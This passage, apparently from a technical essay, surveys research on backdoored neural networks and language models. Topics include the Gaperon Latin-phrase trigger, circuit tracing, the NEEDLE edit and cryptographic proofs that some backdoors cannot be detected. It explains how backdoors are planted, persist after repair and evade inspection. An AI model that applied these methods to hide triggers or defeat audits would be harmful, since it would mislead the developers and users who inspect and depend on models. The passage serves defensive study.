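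In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) mixed the weights of a backdoored image classifier and a repaired one in varying proportions and recorded how often the trigger worked. They concluded that the two models lie in separate basins, and that models from different repair methods share one. Yet several of the repaired models were fragile despite lying in that shared basin. After five epochs of training on 1,000 pictures, only a few of which contained the trigger, models repaired by two of the leading methods had regained average trigger success rates of about 82% and 85%.

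The repair that held was fine-tuning on triggered pictures with correct labels. On the path from that repaired model to the backdoored one, the trigger stayed ineffective until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the mixture, whereas for the other repairs its success rate passed 20% at around an even mixture. Min and colleagues built on this with a method that computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored model, using reconstructed triggers. After the same retraining, the trigger's average success rate was between about 1% and 7.5%, depending on the setting, and clean accuracy was roughly two points lower than before the repair.

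### Distance as a predictor

Distance is more useful in *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), which studied classifiers that had unlearned specific training pictures, a different problem from removing a backdoor. In a typical case, accuracy on a set of unusual airplane pictures fell to about 50% after unlearning. For many unlearning methods, further training on only the remaining data brought it back to nearly 100%, while a model retrained from scratch stayed at 50%.

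The distance between the original and the unlearned weights predicted which models would resist, and so did whether a straight low-loss path joined them. Models whose weights had moved further resisted better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed methods that push the weights away from the original, and models unlearned this way were considerably more resistant.

Distance from the original weights cannot define backdoor removal, because a large distance is easy to produce without removing anything. Rescaling a ReLU network can move its weights a thousand units from the original without changing its outputs. Fu and Gao's noisy adapter is a less artificial counterexample. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the adapter it disturbs, so the noisy model was roughly 9 units from the poisoned one, while the projected model was less than 3 units away. Both returned to 100% in one epoch.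 Distance may still predict resistance among models that come from ordinary unlearning methods.

Safe models may not all lie in the same basin. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) found low-loss paths between unlearned models, but it also found that some training choices led unlearning into separate basins. Its experiments included a language model made to unlearn news articles.

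A criterion based on regions would therefore need triggered inputs, a way to discount symmetries, and clean models to show what normal resistance to learning the backdoor looks like. One workable version defines the region as all weights from which a given amount of training on given poisoned examples produces the backdoor no faster than it does from clean weights. Once someone has chosen the examples and the training recipe, the weights determine whether a model is in this region. Checking this requires running the training, because none of the distances, angles or singular values above can replace it.

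## Whether a trigger's circuitry can be located and cut out

Removal could be defined in terms of a part of the network instead of a region of weight space. If a limited set of weights makes the Latin phrase work as a trigger, removing the backdoor could mean resetting or deleting those weights. This requires the backdoor to be located in the weights, in the sense defined earlier.

Researchers have looked for a trigger's circuitry in several backdoored language models, including Gaperon. They can usually find a part whose removal stops the trigger from working, but finding a part that only the backdoor uses is much harder.

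### Four ways to have no place of its own

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention block has 32 heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP processes each token position separately, and researchers call its hidden units neurons. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a list of 4,096 numbers that the network keeps for each position. After the last layer, the network uses the list at the last position to compute a score for every possible next token.

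A backdoor is distributed if many components each contribute a little to it. Suppose that after the Latin phrase, ten MLPs each add 1 to a French score, and the model switches to French if the score reaches 8. Deleting any one MLP leaves a score of 9, so the model still switches, but deleting any three leaves 7, which prevents the switch.

A backdoor is redundant if any one of several components is enough to make it work. If three MLPs are each enough, deleting one or two of them leaves the backdoor working. A tester who deletes components one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although deleting all three disables the backdoor.

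A superposed backdoor uses a direction that overlaps with the directions of other features, so deleting it distorts those features too.

Finally, a backdoor can reuse parts of the model that normal behavior depends on. The Latin phrase might activate the same components that the model uses for ordinary French, in which case deleting them would damage its French. This differs from superposition, where two separate features overlap and a more careful edit might spare one of them, because here a single feature serves both the backdoor and ordinary French.

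A single backdoor can have several of these properties at once.

### Three features in two dimensions

A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. A network can still store three features in it if their directions overlap, which works best when the features rarely occur together. Suppose the features are the trigger T, French F and legal vocabulary L, with directions of length 1 at 120° to one another:

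T = (1, 0), F = (−0.5, 0.866), L = (−0.5, −0.866)

The cosine between any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. A later layer can measure a feature by how far the activation extends along its direction. If only French is present, the activation is F, and the measurements are 1 for French and −0.5 for the other two. A unit that ignores negative values then registers only French.

Suppose somebody removes the backdoor by projecting out T, which sets the first coordinate to zero. French becomes (0, 0.866) and legal vocabulary becomes (0, −0.866). The squared length of each falls from 1 to 0.75, and the cosine between them goes from −0.5 to −1, so they become opposites. If a French legal text contains both features at full strength, the original activation is (−1, 0), and its dot product with each original feature direction is 0.5. After the projection, the activation is (0, 0), the same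 as for a text with neither feature.

Projecting out a direction reduces the squared length of another feature from 1 to 1 − c², where c is the cosine between them. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so projecting out one reduces the other's squared length by only 0.02%. Superposition is therefore a serious obstacle only where the backdoor's direction overlaps a lot with a feature that the model's normal performance depends on.

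### Undoing the poisoned updates layer by layer

Li and Kim planted their own backdoors in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model with 32 layers, so they knew how far the poisoned training had moved each weight. They could undo that change in some components, keep it in others, and see whether the trigger still worked. The trigger still worked after they reset all the attention weights, but not after they reset all the MLPs.

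They then reset runs of consecutive MLPs. The backdoor survived until the run was 12 layers long, regardless of where the run started. When they also reset the attention weights in the same layers, four to six layers were enough to remove it. The backdoor even survived when they shuffled the changes that training had made to the MLPs, so that one layer's MLP received another's change.

Li and Kim conclude that the backdoor is distributed and redundant, but their results don't quite support their further claim that a single changed MLP can pass the behavior on to the output. Resetting 12 MLPs removed the backdoor even though 20 changed ones remained. A better explanation would be that many layers add to a score and the backdoor fires when the score passes a threshold. This would also explain why shuffling did no harm, since all the layers add to the same residual stream. The table of these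 tests lists only whether the backdoor persisted, not its success rate, so a gradual decline could look like a sudden stop.

Other studies have found narrower locations. Li and Kim mention a study of models with up to 355 million weights that traced backdoors mainly to early MLPs, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* cites one in which deleting about 3% of attention heads could be enough to remove the backdoor. The models, attacks and tests differ, so these results may all be correct for the backdoors studied.

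Li and Kim look for the parts of a model that backdoors tend to use. They make six pairs of copies of the suspect model, then train one copy in each pair with a new backdoor and the other on clean data alone. Subtracting the clean copy's weights from the backdoored copy's shows what the poisoned data changed. They pick the MLP channels (single neurons with their weights) that changed a lot and in similar directions across the six pairs, reset them, and fine-tune the model on 200 clean examples. In the 7-billion-weight model they reset 3% of the channels, and the average success rate of five attacks that make the model refuse requests fell from 82% to 6.7%. In a 13-billion-weight model they reset 8%, and the rate fell from 85% to 26%.

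The choice of channels matters. In a version of the method that edits only a LoRA adapter, Li and Kim zeroed 35% of the MLP changes and cut one refusal attack's success rate to 10.7%. Pruning the same share of channels by weight size left it at 94.5%. But ranking channels only by how much the poison changed them worked as well as the full method, at 10.3%, while ranking them only by consistency across backdoors left the rate at 77%. This is only weak evidence that different backdoors use the same circuitry, because the method may just be finding channels that are easy to poison.

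### The path of the Latin phrase through Gaperon-8B

Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in Gaperon-8B by activation patching. They ran the model on an English passage with the Latin phrase and recorded its activations. They then replaced the phrase's tokens with noise, which brought back English, and repeated this noisy run with one component's recorded activation put back. The share of the original French score that returns is the component's recovery:

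recovery = (patched score − noisy score) / (original score − noisy score)

Scores in the study were typically around 5.5 with the phrase and −0.9 with noise. If patching one component raises the score from −0.9 to 3.1, it recovers 4.0 of the 6.4-point gap, or about 62%.

That was the recovery for the MLP in the last layer. Early attention heads, in layers 3 to 7, gather information about the phrase's nine tokens at the last position. Kulumba and colleagues patched 128 heads in four of these layers one at a time, and none recovered more than about 3%. The top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. No MLP between the early heads and the last layer contributed positively. The attention component in layer 17 recovered 22%, but this varied widely between prompts.

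So the recognition of the phrase is distributed, while its conversion into French is concentrated in one MLP. Between these two steps, the signal travels only through the last position. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the activation there in any single layer, the French score fell by at least about 95% of the gap between the original and noisy runs.

The last position is a location in the text, and the model applies the same weights at every position, so the result does not identify any weights to delete. The last position also carries the model's information about the next word, including information unrelated to the trigger. Six of the ten outputs that Kulumba and colleagues examined under noise were degenerate, with repeated characters or fragments of code. Replacing the trigger tokens with common English words did less damage, but corrupting the last position could still produce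 nonsense. They did not measure the damage systematically.

The signal is also hard to recognize. Kulumba and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations at each layer to tell French from English text. The classifiers labeled triggered passages as English through most of the middle and late layers, and as French only at the end. The researchers describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's French direction, but add that this direction is poorly defined in many of those layers, so the patching results are better evidence than the geometry. Either way, an inspector who searched the middle layers for signs of French would probably miss the trigger.

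### Heads that also handle ordinary French

The final MLP processes the trigger's signal together with the signal for natural French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the same kind of sharing among attention heads. They used Gaperon models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, and 1,000 English web passages with translations.

To find the trigger heads, the researchers compared passages containing the real Latin phrase with passages containing a fake one of the same length, and ranked heads by how much each raised the probability of the French continuation. To find the language heads, they compared French passages with English ones, without any trigger. They then took the top ten heads from each ranking and computed the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

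The index for the 8-billion-weight model was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. Each list had ten heads, so the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Across all three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads.

Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers hijack components the model already had. This describes part of the mechanism well, but between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not top language heads. For German, deleting the shared heads made the model much worse at predicting the continuation than deleting random heads did. For French, the two deletions did not differ significantly in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that this is because French is close to a default for models trained on so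 much of it. The result could also arise if other heads can do the work of the deleted ones.

Both explanations count against deleting heads as a repair. In German, the deletion damages the model's ordinary use of the language, and in French it may have little effect. Lasnier and colleagues warn that naive deletion could degrade the model's general abilities.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

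Antoun and colleagues searched the same models for components smaller than an attention head or an MLP. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, or candidate features, from a large dictionary. They tested whether each feature detects the trigger, meaning it is active on triggered prompts and inactive on ordinary text and translation requests, and whether deleting it stops the switch.

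Many features detect the trigger almost perfectly, but few control the model's response to it. In layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, one feature in the attention output separated triggered prompts from the rest without error, yet deleting the selected features there did not reduce the rate of French output. Deleting the selected features in the residual stream reduced the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3% with one autoencoder, and the rate of German after the German trigger from 92% to zero with another.

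A feature can also track the trigger because it is a later effect of the trigger. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but most of its activity was outside those prompts. Deleting the selected features in that layer left the rate of French about the same (71% before and 77% after). By that point, earlier layers have already determined that the output will be French, and the feature reflects this.

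These are the best results from a search over many settings, so an auditor shouldn't expect to match them. They also came from autoencoders trained on text in which Antoun and colleagues had raised the share of triggered examples to about 1%. When the training text contained no triggers, as it would for an auditor who doesn't know the phrase, the results were less clear. One feature in layer 15 could make the model respond in French to ordinary English prompts 91% of the time. But replacing the activations with that autoencoder's approximation had already cut French responses to the trigger to 16%, so little of the backdoor was left for testing deletion. In layer 26, where the test was valid, deletion reduced French responses to the trigger from 75% to 39%.

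The 3% result is the closest anyone has come to cutting out the Latin phrase's effect inside the model. But it measures only the model's behavior after the phrase, and a feature that carries the signal to switch to French could have other uses.

### One direction that many layers write to

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* makes the best case for a compact backdoor. The researchers planted three behaviors (an insult, a refusal and a hidden key in generated code), each with two triggers, in two models of about 4 billion weights each. They estimated a separate backdoor direction for each layer they edited, then changed the weights so that the layer's attention and MLP outputs had no component along that direction. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 1.7% on the Gemma model and from 99.1% to 5.0% on the Qwen model.

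This is compatible with Li and Kim's finding that the backdoor is spread over many MLPs, because a backdoor can be distributed across many weights and still have a single direction in the activations. For example, ten MLPs can each add 1 to the residual stream along the same direction. The NEEDLE edit accounts for this by changing the output matrices of 23 consecutive layers in the Gemma model.

The direction overlapped substantially with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. The table gives results for one case, the Gemma model with the insult backdoor and a single-word trigger.

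| Edit | Attack success rate | Rise in harmful responses | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5% | 14.0 points | 0.3% |
| Also preserve one refusal direction | 2.0% | 11.6 points | 0.7% |
| Also preserve four refusal directions (the full method) | 3.0% | 5.8 points | 0.2% |
| Full method on all 34 layers | 0% | 2.1 points | 4.1% |

A two-dimensional example shows how an edit can preserve refusal. As in the earlier projection example, let the refusal direction be r = (1, 0), the backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8), and one column of a weight matrix (5, 5). Plain projection subtracted 7b and left (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along b, but the refusal component dropped from 5 to 0.8. The NEEDLE edit moves the column only at right angles to r, to (5, −3.75). The component along b is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 3.75 = 0, and the refusal component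 is still 5.

This edit is larger than plain projection, moving the column by 8.75 instead of 7, and the gap grows with the overlap between b and r. If their cosine were 0.99, the edit would have to be about seven times as large as plain projection. If the two directions coincided, no edit could remove one and keep the other.

The method did worst on the backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests. On Qwen, 11.5% of those attacks still worked after the edit with one trigger and 15.5% with another, while none of the code attacks did. This may be because a backdoor that causes refusals reuses the circuitry that the method is designed to protect.

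The 14-point figure comes from one model and one attack, and the effect on safety varied a lot between attacks, so its exact size deserves little weight. The method also requires knowing the trigger in advance, and it did less well in Fu and Gao's separate test. The table's comparison is still informative because the first three edits remove the same direction and differ mainly in what they protect.

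### Removing one backdoor and losing others

If backdoors share parts, repairing one could affect the rest. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* tests this with eight backdoors in each of several Llama and Qwen models. Each trigger consisted of three rare words and made the model switch to French or German, write something positive or negative, say its name was Bob or Alice, or continue in upper or lower case. The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model to continue normally after that trigger.

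In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either of the case backdoors. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one nearly unchanged. Removing any other type of backdoor left the Bob and Alice backdoors mostly intact. The same amount of training without any triggers suppressed none of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

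In Gaperon-8B, which acquired its language triggers during pre-training, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. This fits with Antoun and colleagues' finding that some features detected both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in that model. They found no such features in the 10 layers they could compare in the 1-billion-weight version.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how far removing one backdoor moved the activations of each head and MLP, then compared these changes with those needed to remove another. The more similar the changes, the lower the second backdoor's remaining success rate. The average rank correlation (where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly) was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. But some correlation would be expected even if the backdoors shared no parts, because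 once a backdoor stops working, the model treats its trigger like ordinary text, and the model's activations should then resemble those after a direct removal.

The paper acknowledges a simpler explanation. All eight triggers are sequences of three rare words, so the models may have learned to ignore such sequences in general. A defender could still use this effect by planting a backdoor and removing it in the hope of disabling unknown ones, but it would not show that the backdoors had a common part.

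Shared effects are awkward for a structural definition, whichever explanation is right. The weight changes that remove the German backdoor also disable the French one, so it is arbitrary to say the changed weights belong to the German backdoor.

### The dispute over superposition

The example with three features assumes that real networks store features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and in late 2026 researchers disagreed about how much they do. Anthropic (2023) set out the common view that individual neurons are a poor unit for understanding a network, because many respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was the leading explanation for such neurons, and it motivated the use of sparse autoencoders.

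In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata attributed the confusing neurons in the last layer of that image model to problems with its architecture and to weak tools. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presented the essay as a working hypothesis.

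Similar results have been reported for language models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports a test that kept only the most active neurons for each token. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each active block raised the loss of a 35-billion-weight model by only 2.9%.

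That figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, so somebody tracing a behavior has more neurons to follow in a larger model.

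In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model seems to respond to unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the question of who wrote the fourth Gospel, but it contributes the name John in both contexts.

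If they are right, superposition is a smaller obstacle than many people thought, at least inside MLPs. But this does little to help locate a backdoor. Deleting the John neuron would affect both facts, even though the neuron has one clear job. Similarly, a neuron that only adds French words would be used for both the Latin phrase and ordinary French. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are distributed even when each neuron is easy to interpret.

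The evidence about neurons also does not remove the overlap that the NEEDLE experiments found in the residual stream. Every neuron in every layer adds its own vector to the stream, and a model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so those vectors cannot all be at right angles to each other.

The inputs a finding covers also matter. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this point about the Goodfire results, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behavior in unexpected situations. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor trigger. A neuron that does one thing on web pages might do another after three particular Latin words, and a sample of ordinary text would be unlikely to reveal this.

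Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in fine-tuned models, some of which had deliberately planted backdoors, to the same neuron in the base model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behavior. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions the neurons already had, which agrees with what Lasnier and colleagues found for attention heads. An auditor can therefore learn from the weights that something is wrong even if there is no separate backdoor to delete.

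### Which structural definitions survive

Under the most natural structural definition, a backdoor has been removed when its circuit is gone. This assumes that the backdoor has only one circuit, but the Latin phrase has several candidates. One engineer might edit the early heads so that they no longer gather the phrase at the last position. Another might edit the final MLP so that it no longer turns the signal into French, though the model would still recognize the phrase. Either edit could stop the backdoor, even though the two change none of the same weights.

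A backdoor is also harder to locate when it is distributed across components. In the example with ten MLPs and a threshold of 8, deleting any three MLPs disables the backdoor, and deleting fewer does not. There are 120 ways to choose three MLPs out of ten, and no reason to call any one of these sets the backdoor.

A definition could instead name a direction and require that no layer writes along it. This requirement is precise, and anyone who knows the direction can check it from the weights with a few multiplications. But a clean model would almost certainly fail the test, because nothing forces its layers to avoid that direction completely. An edited model can also pass and still have a working backdoor, as the remaining refusal attacks on Qwen show.

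One can still claim that a set of weights is necessary for the backdoor, in the sense that replacing them with specified values brings the gap between triggered and ordinary French below a threshold while keeping chosen abilities within a tolerance. The claim has to include the replacement values, because resetting weights to their values before the poisoning, as Li and Kim did, is a different operation from deleting them. Once all this is specified, the model's weights determine whether the claim is true, and it can be true of many different sets of weights.

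Under this version, the set need not be unique, and it may contain more than the backdoor. The version also depends on behavior, since the threshold and the tolerance both refer to what the model does on chosen inputs. The stronger claim, that a particular part is the backdoor and nothing else, is justified for an attacker's separate LoRA adapter on a clean base model. No one has found such a part for a trigger that a model learned during pre-training, such as the Latin phrase.

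## Backdoors that no efficient inspection of weights can find

Auditors can sometimes tell from the weights that a model has a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, some models have backdoors that no auditor can detect from the weights in a feasible amount of time.

### Telling two kinds of model apart

Suppose an inspector receives a model that is equally likely to come from an honest training program or from one that plants a backdoor. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if no feasible test identifies the source noticeably more often than a blind guess, which is right half the time. A test is feasible if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. An advantage over guessing is noticeable unless it shrinks faster than one over every such power.

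Random number generators give a simple example. A program can stretch a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits that look random. Nearly all truly random strings of that length cannot be produced from any seed, so whether a given string has a seed is a definite fact about it. But trying all 2¹²⁸ seeds is as infeasible as trying every nine-token string. For a well-designed program, nobody knows a much faster method, though nobody has proved that none exists.

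The earlier limit on weight tests under (ε, δ)-unlearning applied to every inspector. Computational indistinguishability limits only inspectors with bounded computing power.

### What the 2022 theorems cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who orders a classifier from an untrusted trainer. The trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. If a bank used the classifier to screen loan applications, the trainer could sell applicants small edits that guarantee approval.

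"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" includes a theorem about black-box inspectors, who can run a model but not look inside it. The theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. It shows that no efficient black-box inspector can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

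Finding a trigger remains infeasible for someone who reads the weights, but the theorem does not guarantee that the network will look normal. An auditor could therefore know that the network has a backdoor and still be unable to produce a trigger.

The white-box theorem shows that a backdoor's existence can also be hidden from an efficient inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It covers a much narrower class of models, random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer with random weights that stay fixed while training sets the output weights. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for random one-layer ReLU networks, assuming that it is hard to find a fully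 connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

In both white-box cases, the trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A completely accurate training log could still fail to reveal the attack, because the tampered numbers look random. The customer could prevent this by supplying the random numbers.

Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. The same paper proves that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the loss. An owner would probably notice that training had no effect. The paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can also resist training in this way.

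### Any training method, followed by obfuscation

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, dropped the restriction to simple networks but required the network to be obfuscated. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same thing but its code is very hard to understand. They assume that a company trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. They prove that the company can then plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

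The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes it impossible to efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally large programs that compute the same function. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. The theorem also compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has gone through the same obfuscation, so it does not apply to weights released unchanged after training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) avoids obfuscation, which is still impractical, and gives a hardness result for pre-trained image classifiers with several layers. The result assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data,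 is hard.

### Fixed by the weights but not readable

In the white-box theorem, a backdoored network's weights determine how it responds to every altered input, and its trainer can demonstrate the backdoor at any time. But an efficient test that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks will flag only negligibly more than 5% of the backdoored ones. If a backdoor were defined as a mark in the weights that an inspector could find, these networks would count as clean, with no backdoor to remove.

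Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that some deep networks can contain a backdoor that even an inspector with unlimited computing power cannot detect. The result covers networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers roughly preserve distances, and whose inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. The backdoor's key lets its owner turn any input into a quite different one with nearly the same output. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find such pairs.

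If the first layer has n inputs and m outputs, the distributions of honest and backdoored weights differ by about √(m/n) in total variation distance, which is the largest possible difference between the rates at which a test flags backdoored and honest networks. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so a test that flags 5% of honest networks could flag at most about 15% of backdoored ones.

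The distributions can be this close because honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too. The malicious trainer differs from the honest one only in knowing where they are. Two identical files can therefore differ in whether somebody holds a key, just as they can differ in training history. The weights determine whether some input triggers the behavior, but in this case such an input exists in honestly trained networks as well. The Latin phrase is an easier case because clean models do not switch to French after it.

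Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 result based on lattices, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than the key provides. The backdoor is well hidden, but it gives its owner no special power.

Finding a trigger can be hard even when no cryptography was used to hide it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves this for the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has a trigger, drawn from a finite alphabet, that makes it misbehave on every input. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest of the form "is there a trigger such that, for every input, the network misbehaves?" Certifying that a network is robust involves only the "for every" part. A manageable number of robustness checks therefore cannot settle whether a trigger exists, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity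 theory is false.

Wurm's theorem is about the hardest networks, so a particular network may still be easy to search. The cryptographic theorems are about typical networks from one training procedure. Neither kind of result implies the other.

### Backdoors that models learn from poisoned examples

An attacker who can only poison the data is far more limited than one who controls the random numbers or obfuscates the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who work only through the labels of training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model a rule for recognizing triggers, a defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well as the attacker's.

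Suppose the resulting model misses 2% of triggers and reacts to 0.1% of other inputs. If half the inputs contain triggers, the defender's copy of the rule is wrong on 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 1.05% of inputs. By the same reasoning, poisoning cannot install a rule that nobody can learn efficiently.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

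This is a good answer to the fear that ordinary poisoning could produce an undetectable backdoor, but it assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of triggers, which someone with only Gaperon-8B's weights does not have. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor. It also excludes attackers who use other channels, such as the choice of batches in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment.

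### Recovering a trigger from the model

Language models that learned a backdoor from poisoned examples often reveal the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. It prompts the model with only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, using 510 sampling settings. Poisoned models tend to respond with memorized training text, including poisoned examples that contain the trigger.

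The scanner then collects fragments that recur in these outputs and places each one before ordinary prompts. It ranks the fragments by three signs of a trigger: weak attention from the rest of the prompt to the fragment, more predictable output, and output that differs from the model's usual one. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten highest-ranked fragments substantially changes the model's behavior.

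The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and it flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. If one model in ten had a fixed-sentence backdoor, a clean scan would lower the probability that a given model has one from 10% to about 1.3%.

Searching for a trigger is easier than you would expect from the number of possible nine-token strings, partly because triggers are often imprecise. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

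Bullwinkel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they note that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger. They tested mostly fixed triggers learned in fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well the scanner would detect the Latin phrase that the Gaperon models learned in pre-training.

Triggers defined by meaning seem harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free sampling on a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known backdoor behavior and tried to find its trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

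### Removal without detection

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

Suppose the correct answer for an input x is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, so the answer for 30 is 8. An attacker's model is right everywhere except at 30, where it returns 50. A user who wants the answer for 30 can pick a random number r from 0 to 100, say 12, and subtract the model's answer for 12 from its answer for 30 + 12 = 42, which gives 92 − 84 = 8. The result is wrong only if r is 0 or 30, 2 of the 101 possible values. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user needs to know that answers are proportional to inputs, but doesn't need to know that the factor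 is 7 or that 30 is the trigger.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for several classes of tasks. If the true labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial of real-valued inputs, their methods can correct the answer for any single input. If the labels are close to a Fourier-heavy function, their method produces an entire clean model. A Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, correlates strongly with whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even.

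The assumptions concern the true labels, not the model, which the attacker may have designed. The methods only query the model, so they work even if its backdoor is undetectable. They succeed if their output has nearly the same distribution as that of a clean model that does not depend on the supplied model. Like (ε, δ)-unlearning, this criterion compares distributions, but it does not require anyone to identify the poisoned data. The methods must also use fewer resources than learning the task from scratch, because otherwise the owner could discard the model and train a new one.

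No such method can work for every data distribution. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, lists as an open question whether natural language has the structure these methods need. Repairing Gaperon-8B this way would require working out the right continuation of one passage from the model's continuations of other, random passages.

Randomized smoothing needs less structure. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the model's majority answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the copies give the same answer, the majority answer cannot change within a distance of 0.64 from the input. An attacker can defeat this by moving the input more than 0.64, or by corrupting the model's answers throughout the region around the input.

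Smoothing and the methods that correct individual answers leave the weights unchanged. A company could use them to give safe answers from a model whose weights still contain the backdoor, so the service would be safe but the backdoor would not have been removed from the weights. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defense that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed published model. The result requires several cryptographic assumptions and is about adversarial inputs in general, not backdoors.

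### When a defender can win

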